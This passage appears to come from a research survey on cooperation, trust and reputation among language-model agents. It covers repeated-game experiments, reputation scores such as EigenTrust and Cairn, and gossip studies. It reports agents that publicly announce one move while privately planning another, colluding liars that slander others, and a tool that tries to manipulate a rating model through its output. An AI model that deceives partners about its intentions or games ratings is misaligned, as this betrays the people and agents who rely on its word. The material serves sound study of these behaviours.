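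Liu and colleagues then tested whether the longer prompt itself was the problem. They kept 80 rounds of the trust game in view but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the content of the history mattered and not just its length. Plausibly, an agent with a short memory forgives by accident, because a defection drops out of view after two rounds, much as a limited boycott ends after a few weeks. An agent with 80 rounds in view would keep finding reasons to retaliate and so behave more like grim trigger.

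Written reasoning often made the problem worse. With 80 rounds in view, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its move, but 7% of the time when it first reasoned in writing, the largest gap for this model in any of the four games. The model tended to list past defections in its reasoning, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the decline by further training Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all taken from the public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation in the trust game rose from 35% to 100%, and it improved in the other three games too. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not for the move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned either to look ahead or just to cooperate.

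All these agents kept the same partners throughout a game, which probably helped them cooperate, since the CoopEval benchmark found that models cooperate less when partners change.

### Promises that agents plan to break

Real agents can also talk before they act. In Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *When Agents Lie*, groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose its actual move. It then saw everyone's moves and gave each of the others a trust score, which it could consult in the next round. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

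How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but did 62% of the time in one where a single volunteer had to take a loss for the group. Across games, GPT-5.2 ranged from 15% to 97% and Llama from 10% to 99%. In the games with the most broken announcements, models had privately planned the deviation more than 90% of the time. The exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer game, which had planned fewer than 5% of its deviations.

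The prompts may have encouraged this, since each agent was told to maximise its own outcome and was asked separately what it intended to do and what it would say in public. An agent can also break its announcement by cooperating. In the diner's dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each has an incentive to order the expensive dish at the others' expense. Groups of Llama agents regularly announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everybody better off.

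Repetition made some agents more truthful. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents for the diner's dilemma, both models began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round they always announced the expensive dish truthfully, and their average trust scores had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. But they still ordered it every time, so each earned 2 a round instead of the 3 they would have earned if all had ordered the cheap dish. They had learned to predict one another but not to cooperate. Without Claude, a group of five GPT-5.2 agents kept breaking 90–100% of their announcements to the end.

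A single Llama agent among four Claude agents did much worse, earning an average of 0.02 a round while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Apparently, this was because it ordered the cheap dish whenever they said they would, trusting them to do the same. The gap persisted for all ten rounds, even though the Llama agent saw after every round that they had broken their word. A partner like this gives others no reason to be honest, however long the relationship lasts. Shi and colleagues found much smaller gaps in most of the other games, where an agent that keeps its word doesn't directly make money for those that break theirs.

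### How far the results depend on the prompt

The formatting of a prompt should be irrelevant, but it can affect cooperation as much as how long agents expect to keep playing. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt described the agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, using prose, a bulleted list or a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with the prose. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation fell by 83 points when the chance of the match ending rose from 10% to 75%.

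The effect of the format was about as large in Claude Haiku 4.5 (77 points), smaller in Gemini 2.5 Flash (36 points) and almost absent in DeepSeek V3.2 (1 point). Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation. By contrast, Ye and colleagues found that the layout of the history mostly changed cooperation by less than 10 points, so the layout of an agent's memory seems to matter much less than its content.

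None of this explains the contrast between Gemini and GPT-4o mini, because Payne and Alloui-Cros gave both models identical prompts and changed only the probability. But they tried only one wording, and a different wording might have made the models respond more or less strongly to that probability.

Huynh and colleagues found more effects of this kind. Agents cooperated less in Vietnamese than in English in the public goods game, and when the prompt described them as selfish, cooperation was between zero and about 2%. In a separate prisoner's dilemma, they multiplied every payoff by 0.1 or by 10. This doesn't change the honesty condition, because the gain from cheating and the later loss scale equally. Yet GPT-4o defected more at small stakes, while Mistral Large tended to defect more at large ones.

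Software errors can be mistaken for a model's strategy. Pechon-Elkins and Chun discovered that a length limit in their first experiments had cut off some models' answers before they gave a move, and that the program had silently recorded a fixed move instead. The error contaminated measurements in all their games and invalidated the published results for one model, Kimi K2. Models that reason at length are especially likely to be cut off, so a finding that they cooperate unusually often or rarely should be checked against the raw transcripts.

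It is also unclear whether the models are working out what to do or recalling what books say about a famous game. The game is certainly in their training data. GPT-4o mini named the prisoner's dilemma in at least one of its explanations, and other explanations included guesses that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat. Akata and colleagues called the two moves "F" and "J" to disguise the game, but a model could still recognise it from the payoffs.

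Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory would be of limited use in their tournaments, because the chance of ending varied and some opponents were unpredictable. This makes it unlikely that Gemini was just repeating a favourite strategy. But it doesn't rule out recall, because the same books explain that cooperation needs a long future, and a model could have learned that along with tit-for-tat. A stronger test, which none of the experiments described here ran, would present the game as an ordinary purchase, such as the weekly dataset, without a payoff table, and check whether the agent still responds to the chance of another order.

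### Newer models and the theory's prediction

Newer models don't show a steady trend towards cooperation or defection. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the newer models cooperated more than the older ones when matches were likely to last many rounds. The early reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected almost every time, but most of the later models in Yue's tournament cooperated readily. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the most recent models in any of these experiments, always ordered the expensive dish when they dined together. The games and prompts differed too much to tell how much of the difference in behavior comes from the models, and developers have since released more capable ones.

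Above the threshold, the theory allows for distrust as well as honesty, so o1's defection at a δ of 0.75 doesn't contradict it. Behavior below the threshold is a sharper test, because a self-interested agent should defect there. Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept cooperating, which suggests that the prospect of future business wasn't what kept them honest. If so, they wouldn't become more reliable under a longer contract, or necessarily less reliable under a shorter one.

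Competition could still push a market towards the theory's predictions even if few models calculate as it assumes. GPT-4o mini gained a copy when the chance of ending was 10% and disappeared when it was 75%. Businesses might similarly replace agents that lose them money, leaving those whose habits suit the incentives. That would favour honest agents where relationships are long and agents like Gemini where they are short. Gemini's surviving copies ended up defecting against one another, scoring 1 a round when they could have had 3.

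Until such a selection has happened, the buyer in the dataset example can't infer much from δ alone. A 90% chance of another order gives the company behind the supplier good reason to want clean deliveries, but its agent may not act on it. The agent's behavior could also change if the company rewrites its instructions as a bulleted list, even if the price, the contract and the chance of another order stay the same.

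## How can a record made with some agents earn the trust of others?

When agents rarely meet twice, third parties have to provide the threat that keeps them honest. Economists call this community enforcement, and how well it works depends on what the other agents know.

### Punishment without records

In theory, agents may need to know very little about each other. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example where a community sustains cooperation even though each agent knows only its own experience. Suppose 1,000 agents pair up at random every week for the dataset swap, without learning who their partners are. Each agent cleans its data until a partner sends it junk, then sends junk to everyone from then on. If one agent cheats, its victim starts cheating too, and the two of them turn two more the following week. The number of cheats roughly doubles each week,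 so after about ten weeks most of the community is cheating and the first cheat has few honest partners left to exploit.

The punishment arrives late, so agents have to care more about the future than a fixed pair would. With the payoffs of the dataset swap, δ must be about 0.95 in a community of 1,000, compared with 0.6 for two agents that always meet each other. But because of the doubling, the collapse takes only about twice as long among a million agents as among a thousand.

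One accidental bad file could set off the same collapse. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) shows that a modified version of these "contagious" punishments still works with small amounts of noise. In one variant, the community occasionally restarts cooperation in response to a public signal.

A few agents that always cheat are a bigger problem than occasional accidents. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes a proof that if each agent has even a tiny fixed chance of being such a cheat, nearly everyone in a large enough anonymous community defects in every equilibrium, however patient they are. This happens because one more cheat hardly changes the overall level of cheating, so a self-interested agent can copy the habitual cheats without noticeably harming its own future. It seems safe to assume that an open market for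 AI agents will include at least a few that are broken or malicious.

Being able to recognise each other isn't enough for agents to sustain cooperation if any two of them rarely meet. To punish the right agents, the community has to keep track of everyone, but each agent sees only one partner's behaviour per round. By the time it has learned enough about a thousand others, the punishment is too far off to deter anyone. Wolitzky reports that gossip can make cooperation possible again, because partners who start by telling each other what they think of everyone else learn far more from each meeting.

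Contagion also works less well for ordinary purchases than for swaps. A buyer that has just received junk knows that nearly all other suppliers are still honest, so it would lose money by boycotting them all. It would rather know which suppliers to avoid. Kandori's other main result, which covers this case, is that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if every agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically.

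In laboratory experiments, Camera and Casari found that anonymous human strangers could sustain cooperation, but that some ways of monitoring and punishing one another helped significantly. Most subjects were selective about whom they punished.

### The trouble with image scoring

Theorists usually study indirect reciprocity with a donation game, in which one agent, the donor, can give up something to provide another agent with a larger benefit. Suppose the donor can clean another agent's dataset, and doing so loses it 3 points and gains the recipient 5. The recipient gives nothing in return, but other agents learn what the donor did, and one of them may later have the chance to help it.

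The simplest rule for this game is image scoring. An agent's score is good if it helped last time and bad if it refused, and donors help only agents with good scores. As *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* explains, the rule uses only first-order information, so a donor's score depends on whether it helped and not on whom it was asked to help.

Suppose agent B has a bad score because it refused to help someone. It now asks agent A, which has a good score, to clean its data. If A refuses, as the rule requires, it saves 3 but its own score turns bad. When A later needs help from agent C, C sees only that A refused somebody and turns A away, so A loses 5 because it punished B.

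A therefore does better by helping B, since it loses only 3 by doing so. But if every donor reasons like this, B always gets help despite its bad score, and a bad score no longer deters anyone. If donors follow the rule anyway, A is punished for refusing B, then C for refusing A, and so on.

### Standing and the leading eight

Standing rules solve this by taking into account whom the donor refused. Refusing an agent in good standing is bad, but refusing one in bad standing is acceptable. Two well-known versions differ only in how they treat a donor that helps a cheat:

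| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good agent | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good agent | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad agent | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad agent | Bad | Good | Good |

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, derive a condition that shows why the last row matters. A donor should help when

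(chance of a good name after helping − chance after refusing) × value of a good name > cost of helping.

Under all three rules in the table, a good name is worth 5, the benefit of being helped once more. A rule is stable only if the left side of the condition is above 3 when the recipient is good and below 3 when the recipient is bad. Under image scoring it is 5 in both cases, so donors gain by helping bad recipients too. Simple Standing and Stern Judging both meet the condition, with 5 for a good recipient and 0 and −5 respectively for a bad one. The condition also limits how often the community can assign the wrong label. At a 10% error rate, the 5 falls to 4, which is still enough. At 20% it falls to 3, and donors no longer gain by helping good agents.

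A rule could also depend on the donor's own previous standing. With good and bad as the only labels, there are 4,096 ways to pair a rule for judging with a rule for acting. According to *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, an exhaustive search found only eight pairs that sustain cooperation and resist both agents that always defect and rare agents that act differently. Researchers call these pairs the leading eight, and they include both standing rules in the table.

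Glynatsi and colleagues list what the eight norms have in common. Good agents help each other and keep their good name by doing so. Any agent that refuses to help a good one becomes bad. A good agent can refuse to help a bad one without losing its good name, and a bad agent can recover by helping a good one. The norms differ only in how they treat a good agent that helps a bad one and meetings between two bad agents.

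Markets often don't need such elaborate rules. Wolitzky points out that the problem with first-order records largely disappears if agents can punish by walking away. In the weekly purchase, a buyer earns 2 from an honest supplier and 0 if it walks away, so it has no reason to avoid an honest supplier and claim to be punishing it. Other agents therefore don't have to judge why the buyer walked away, and a count of the supplier's good and bad deliveries can be enough. The standing rules matter more where both sides can cheat, as in the dataset swap.

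A learning agent may also fail to discover how to behave under such rules. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) placed single learners in populations that followed Simple Standing or Stern Judging. Learners trained with several standard reinforcement-learning methods ended up acting the same way whatever their partner's reputation, because the reward for a good reputation comes late and through third parties. A learner trained with a new method that explicitly modelled how the other agents would react reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation.

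### When opinions differ

The leading eight work well when everyone agrees on who is good. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* notes that the original analysis relied on a central authority to assign every reputation. If agents instead form private opinions from what they happen to see, one mistake can spread.

Suppose C mistakenly believes that A refused to help a good agent. C now considers A bad and refuses to help it. D doesn't share C's belief, so it sees C refuse a good agent and marks C as bad. Another agent that made the same mistake as C thinks C was right to refuse. The agents now disagree about C as well as A, which will affect how they judge whoever deals with C next. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, note that a population can split in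 this way into groups that consider each other bad, even though they all follow the same rule.

Schmid and colleagues replaced the two labels with a range of scores, for example from −5 to 5. Each observed action moves an agent's score by one point, and a score of 0 or higher counts as good, so an agent with a score of 4 still counts as good after one misjudged action. In their simulations, four of the leading eight kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of actions.

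In *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires (2025) models mixed populations of humans and artificial agents. Artificial agents that helped partners with good reputations and refused those with bad ones made the humans more cooperative. Agents that helped everyone encouraged the humans to defect, because a bad reputation was less of a disadvantage. If this carries over to real markets, developers who make their agents as accommodating as possible could weaken the incentive to keep a good reputation, which other agents depend on.

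### Turning reports into a score

Agents can avoid many of these disagreements by reading the same score, calculated from everyone's reports. One of the simplest methods is the beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002. An agent's score is

(good reports + 1) / (good reports + bad reports + 2).

The formula estimates the chance that the next delivery will be good, assuming the observer first considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Adding the extra 1 and 2 has the same effect as counting one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. Without them, a supplier whose only delivery was good would have a perfect score.

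| Record | Score | Weight of the two imaginary reports |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.50 | 100% |
| 9 good, 1 bad | 10/12 = 0.83 | 17% |
| 98 good, 0 bad | 99/100 = 0.99 | 2% |

A buyer in the weekly purchase breaks even if the chance of clean data is 5/7, or about 0.71. A buyer that went by the score alone would avoid the newcomer and buy from the other two. The newcomer's score would reach 0.75 after two good deliveries, but someone has to buy from it first. A buyer with more at stake might demand a score of 0.95.

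The score alone doesn't distinguish a newcomer from a supplier with 50 good and 50 bad deliveries, since both get 0.5. Yu and Singh (2002), in *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management*, avoid this by keeping separate figures for belief that an agent is trustworthy, belief that it is not, and uncertainty. If one witness is 80% convinced that a supplier is trustworthy and 20% uncertain, and another is 90% convinced and 10% uncertain, Yu and Singh's method gives a combined belief of 98%. That is reasonable only if the witnesses have separate evidence, so the method lets agents pass on only what they have experienced themselves.

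A long record can also be out of date. Suppose the supplier with 98 good weekly deliveries starts sending junk every week. Under the plain formula, its score stays above 0.71 until the 39th bad delivery. If reports instead lose half their weight every ten weeks, its score starts at 0.94 and falls below 0.71 after five bad deliveries. But honest agents then also lose the benefit of their old work, and buyers have fewer effective reports to go on.

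Reputation systems differ in how they treat the score of an agent that becomes inactive. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, shrinks all the values used to calculate the score by the same proportion, so the score stays the same but becomes more uncertain. Other systems let the score gradually return to 0.5.

Cutting a record off after a fixed time can make cooperation break down. Wolitzky describes a model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see exactly what a borrower did in each of the last several periods. Lenders will lend to a borrower whose default is about to drop off the record, so the record is in effect one period shorter. The same argument applies to the shorter record, and so on until cooperation breaks down. Cooperation recovers if lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted at some point in those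 periods, so a less detailed record can work better.

### Weighing the reporters

The beta score counts reports from all agents equally. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to reports from trusted agents. Each agent's trust score therefore depends on everyone else's, so EigenTrust starts from a few pre-trusted agents and recalculates until the scores settle.

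Each agent first subtracts its bad experiences with a partner from its good ones, and counts a negative result as zero. It then divides the results by their total, so that everyone has exactly one unit of praise to hand out. In each step, an agent's new trust is

An agent's trust is 0.8 × (the sum, over all reporters, of each reporter's trust × the share of its praise that goes to this agent) + 0.2 × (this agent's share of the pre-trust).

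The operator can change the 0.2 setting. In an example network of five agents, only P is pre-trusted. P gives 3/4 of its praise to Q and 1/4 to R. Q divides its praise equally between P and R, and R gives all of its praise to P. X and Y are allies, and each has filed 100 glowing reports about the other and none about anyone else.

| | P | Q | R | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
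| After step 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Final values | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Final values if R gives X 1/4 of its praise | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

In step 2, for example, R gets 0.8 × (1/4 × 0.20 from P + 1/2 × 0.60 from Q) = 0.28. X and Y have more good reports than anyone else, and the beta formula would give each of them 0.99. EigenTrust gives them 0 because no agent with any trust vouches for them.

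The last row shows how fragile this is. In it, X behaves well towards R, and R gives X a quarter of its praise in return. X and Y then have 0.18 between them, as much as R, because they pass the trust back and forth instead of sharing it with others. All the trust in the network ultimately comes from P, so the choice of pre-trusted agents matters greatly.

EigenTrust values are shares that add up to 1, so Q's 0.29 doesn't mean that 29% of its deliveries are good. The method counts negative experiences as zero, so it can give a known cheat and a stranger the same value. *Deliberative Curation* combines EigenTrust with the beta score, which does record bad reports. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that EigenTrust assumes fairly stable identities and doesn't directly deal with agents whose code changes.

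### Why honest reports are hard to get

Both methods depend on agents reporting what happened, but a buyer gains little from reporting. It has already received its data, and the report mainly helps other buyers. This is presumably part of why only about half of the buyers in Dellarocas's eBay sample left feedback.

Fear of retaliation can keep a victim quiet too. Wolitzky describes a study of eBay trades in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers disproportionately posted their ratings soon after the buyer did, especially when both ratings were negative. A cheated buyer who left an honest rating thus had reason to expect a bad one in return. In 2008 eBay changed the system so that only sellers received ratings. One-sided ratings are harder to adopt when agents both buy and sell, as in the dataset swap, because each side needs to know the other's record.

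Some reporters have a reason to lie. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists collusion, where a group inflates its members' reputations, and bad-mouthing, where an agent files unfair reports about competitors. A supplier that pushes a rival's score below 0.71 could win the rival's customers without improving its own data. One operator might also have created all the reporters, if nothing limits how many agents it can create.

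When reports are scarce, ratings can draw on evidence that agents leave behind anyway. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates ratings from records of 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total. The average payment was about nine cents, and few people would bother to review such a small purchase. But a payment shows only that somebody bought something, and a buyer that paid in advance may have received junk.

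### Cairn, a shared memory for AI agents

Software can also write the reviews. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service where AI agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. An add-on for the coding agent Claude Code automates the rating. After a tool call, a small language model reads an excerpt of the result and gives a score between 0 and 1, with reasons. This removes most of the effort of reviewing, but a malicious tool could try to manipulate the model through the text it returns, so Cairn's guidelines require the model to score such attempts 0.

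Cairn uses the beta score with two changes. Ratings lose half their weight every three days. Cairn also calculates a confidence, n/(n + 3), where n is the total weight of the ratings left after decay, and uses it to pull the score towards 0.5:

final score = confidence × beta score + (1 − confidence) × 0.5.

One terrible rating for a newcomer lowers the beta score to 0.33, but the confidence is only 0.25, so the final score is 0.458 and a single malicious reviewer can't do much damage. Nine perfect ratings and one terrible one, all fresh, give a final score of 0.76. If nobody rates the agent again for nine days, the score falls to 0.55 and the confidence to 0.29, just below the 0.3 that Cairn normally requires before it recommends anything.

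Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations where some agents gave wrong answers, lied in their ratings or did both. For agents that were merely unreliable, the final scores differed from their true success rates by 0.017 on average. The system also caught 95% of the agents that answered correctly for a while and then turned bad. But because ratings fade quickly, these agents gradually came back into use and had to fail again before the system caught them.

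Detection depended heavily on how agents chose their partners. F1, which is 1 if the system flags every liar and nobody else, was 1.00 when agents picked partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured those with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when they refused to use anyone with a score below 0.5 or a confidence below 0.2. An agent that nobody hires gets no new ratings, so there is too little evidence to identify it as a liar. This is less alarming than it sounds, because such an agent also has no customers to cheat. But a filter this strict would also shut out newcomers, whose confidence is zero. Some agents have to keep taking small risks on doubtful ones for the scores to stay informative.

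Cairn's main weakness is that it relies on an honest majority. Slanderers, which rated every other agent 0, did almost no harm while they were a minority. As they approached half of the population, Cairn began to flag nearly all the honest agents as bad. Groups that praised their own members and slandered everyone else also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority. Unlike EigenTrust, Cairn doesn't give more weight to reports from agents with good reputations.

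Chard and colleagues also tried the ratings on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A language model rated three comments by each of 5,000 agents, and a second model largely agreed (r = 0.85). The average ratings had almost no correlation with the upvotes the agents received (r = 0.03), so popularity was a poor guide to what the model considered trustworthy. However, most of the low-rated agents were lazy or self-promoting rather than malicious, and comments on a social network are weak evidence of whether an agent would keep a deal.

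Warnings can also be hard to find. Agents can search Cairn by describing a task, and Chard and colleagues checked how often the tool an agent had used for that task appeared among the top five results. It appeared 72% of the time for most tools, but only 34% of the time for those with mainly bad ratings, because complaints tend to resemble task descriptions less than success stories do. An agent with a particular supplier in mind should therefore look it up by name, since a task search may miss the complaints.

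## Do language-model agents make good use of reputations?

A record can keep agents honest only if other agents act on it. If buyers read complaints about a supplier and order from it anyway, the supplier has no reason to protect its reputation, however carefully the system calculates its score.

An early test, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), had language models play a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Twelve agents played 12 rounds without meeting the same partner twice, and donors could see how their partner had recently behaved. The richest half survived into the next generation, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, cooperation grew among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably grow among those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and shrank among those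 of GPT-4o. Claude's strategies came to use information about how a recipient's own past partners had behaved, which standing rules require.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that this design cannot show that selection caused the trend. A model that reads old strategies and writes a new one might drift towards generosity or towards distrust regardless of which agents survive. Newer models have long since replaced all three models tested, and each society contained copies of only one model, whereas an open market would mix different models.

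### Records compared with other remedies

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with a mixed population of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without written reasoning. In the prompts, they told every model to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels.

The models played four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 2 each and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one player defected, it earned 3 and its partner earned nothing. The public goods game had three players. In the trust game, an investor chose whether to put more money into a business, and the owner chose whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. Both received the lower price, but the seller who named it also got a bonus of 2 and the other paid a penalty of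 2, so each had a reason to undercut.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules around each game. Some agents kept the same partners, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and could see the last three rounds. Others met new partners every round and saw either a simple record of a partner's last three rounds or a fuller one. The fuller record added the histories of that partner's earlier partners, and of their partners, so that an agent could tell a justified refusal from an unprovoked one. When the chance of another round (δ) is 0.8, agents can benefit from being honest in all four games. The highest threshold for fixed partners is 0.625, in the trust game.

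In the table, 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single round | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Same partners every round | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| New partners, simple record | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
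| New partners, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

In a single round, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Fixed partners raised the average score by about 0.5, and the simple record raised it by only half as much. Records worked best in the trust game, which most resembles the weekly purchase, and had almost no effect in the traveller's dilemma. The two versions of Gemini were among the best earners with fixed partners, mediators and contracts, but earned the least with either kind of record.

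In this experiment, a mediator is a program that plays for any agent that delegates its move. If the mediator cooperates when both agents delegate and defects when only one does, an agent risks nothing by delegating, because the mediator will never cooperate with a partner that did not delegate. A contract attaches payments to moves and takes effect only if everyone signs. If each defector in the prisoner's dilemma must pay its partner 2, an agent earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does.

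The agents designed these mediators and contracts and voted on which proposals to use. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, which is why contracts worked better. But the simulation carried out every mediator's plan and every payment automatically. Two agents from different companies would need someone to do that, and a record of past behavior is attractive when they have no such enforcer.

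Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. With fixed partners, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediators or contracts it reached 1.00. In single rounds, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Selection therefore favoured cooperation where cooperating could raise a model's own earnings. They could not do this calculation for reputation because it requires separate results for each pairing of models, which agents with constantly changing partners don't produce. It remains unknown whether selection would improve or worsen the use of records.

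### Why the records did so little

In theory, agents with the fuller record should have done better, since they could apply a standing rule. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way they presented it, did more harm than good. The prompt presented the record as a tree of nested histories, which is hard to read. They also cite Liu and colleagues' finding that long histories can make models less cooperative.

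The harm is less consistent than the averages suggest, though. Tewolde and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with other settings:

| Setting | Simple record | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.7, three rounds visible | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| δ = 0.8, three rounds visible | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| δ = 0.9, three rounds visible | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| δ = 0.8, two rounds visible | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| δ = 0.8, four rounds visible | 0.42 | 0.41 |

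The fuller record did better in two of the five settings. Most of its disadvantage in the main experiment came from the trust game. Showing two rounds instead of three helped with both records, but showing four instead of three made little difference.

The table also shows that agents with the simple record earned more when the future was shorter, which is the opposite of what the honesty condition predicts. The scoring may explain part of this, because the experiment weighted each round by the chance that the game would get that far. The first round therefore made up about 30% of the score at δ = 0.7 but little more than 10% at δ = 0.9. If agents cooperate at first and less later, a lower δ raises the score even if no agent changes its behaviour. With fixed partners, where cooperation held up well, δ made little difference. Chance may also have played a part, since each combination ran only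 three times and individual models' results varied erratically. Claude, for example, did best at δ = 0.8 and about equally badly at 0.7 and 0.9.

Surprisingly, agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. This may not mean that agents fail to reward good conduct, because a partner has no history only in the first round. By the time an agent meets a partner with a record, earlier partners may have cheated it and made it wary of everyone. A fairer comparison would hold the round fixed and vary only the record. *SODE* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which an agent plays a single round against a stranger with a high, medium or low public score. A separate test varies whether the agent knows that others will see its own move.

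The models did at least use records to punish, defecting 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. Their written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of decisions but never mentioned returning a favour, although it sometimes did with fixed partners. If agents expect little from partners with good records, other agents have little reason to build such records.

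The rules may have made this worse, because agents couldn't walk away from a suspected cheat and the simple record didn't show why an agent had defected.

### Gossip

Self-interested agents cooperated far more in an experiment by Zhu, Lin and colleagues (*Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, 2026). The main test was a donation game in which no two agents met more than once. Only the donor and recipient saw whether the donor helped. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism, and later donors could read it.

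In theory, such gossip can sustain cooperation if δ is at least the cost of helping divided by the benefit. The experiment used a δ of 0.99 and communities in which every agent ran on the same model. They helped this often:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
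| DeepSeek V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models. Even with gossip, these mostly refused to help when they knew which round would be the last, while some of the chat models went on helping. Cooperation also tended to rise with δ, especially among reasoning models. These results fit the theory much better than anything in CoopEval, and they are better evidence of reasoning about a known end than the results of the experiments with fixed partners.

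Each agent decided whether to help only four times in a run, which is too few to show that cooperation would last. Results for Kimi and Qwen also varied widely among the five runs, which the averages don't show. And the recipient always posted a message, so the experiment avoided the problem that real buyers often don't leave reviews.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with just a 1 or 0. Cooperation fell sharply when agents had no agreed meaning for the two signals. Even when the prompt explained that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models did worse than they had with written messages. In theory, a truthful yes or no is enough here, but the models apparently needed more, perhaps because readers can also learn from a written complaint how the community expects them to treat the offender.

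Gossip is easy to fake, so the researchers added two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two liars. The ordinary agents compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping agents that repeatedly let them down. However, two liars are easier to handle than the near-majorities of slanderers that defeated Cairn.

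Gossip also fails as a warning if agents share only positive reports. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, found signs of this in RepuNet, a reputation system run by the agents themselves. After each meeting, an agent described its partner, scored it from −1 to 1 and decided whether to keep it as a possible future partner. The agent could also gossip about its partner to others. In a scenario where agents chose whether to join an energy-saving programme, about 90% of the gossip was positive.

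That figure overstates the bias, because 85% of the agents were joining by the end, so there was little to complain about. But other experiments also suggest a bias. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, when a donor refused to help, reasoning models mostly criticised it, while chat models mostly posted neutral comments. RepuNet's main experiments used GPT-4o mini, a chat model.

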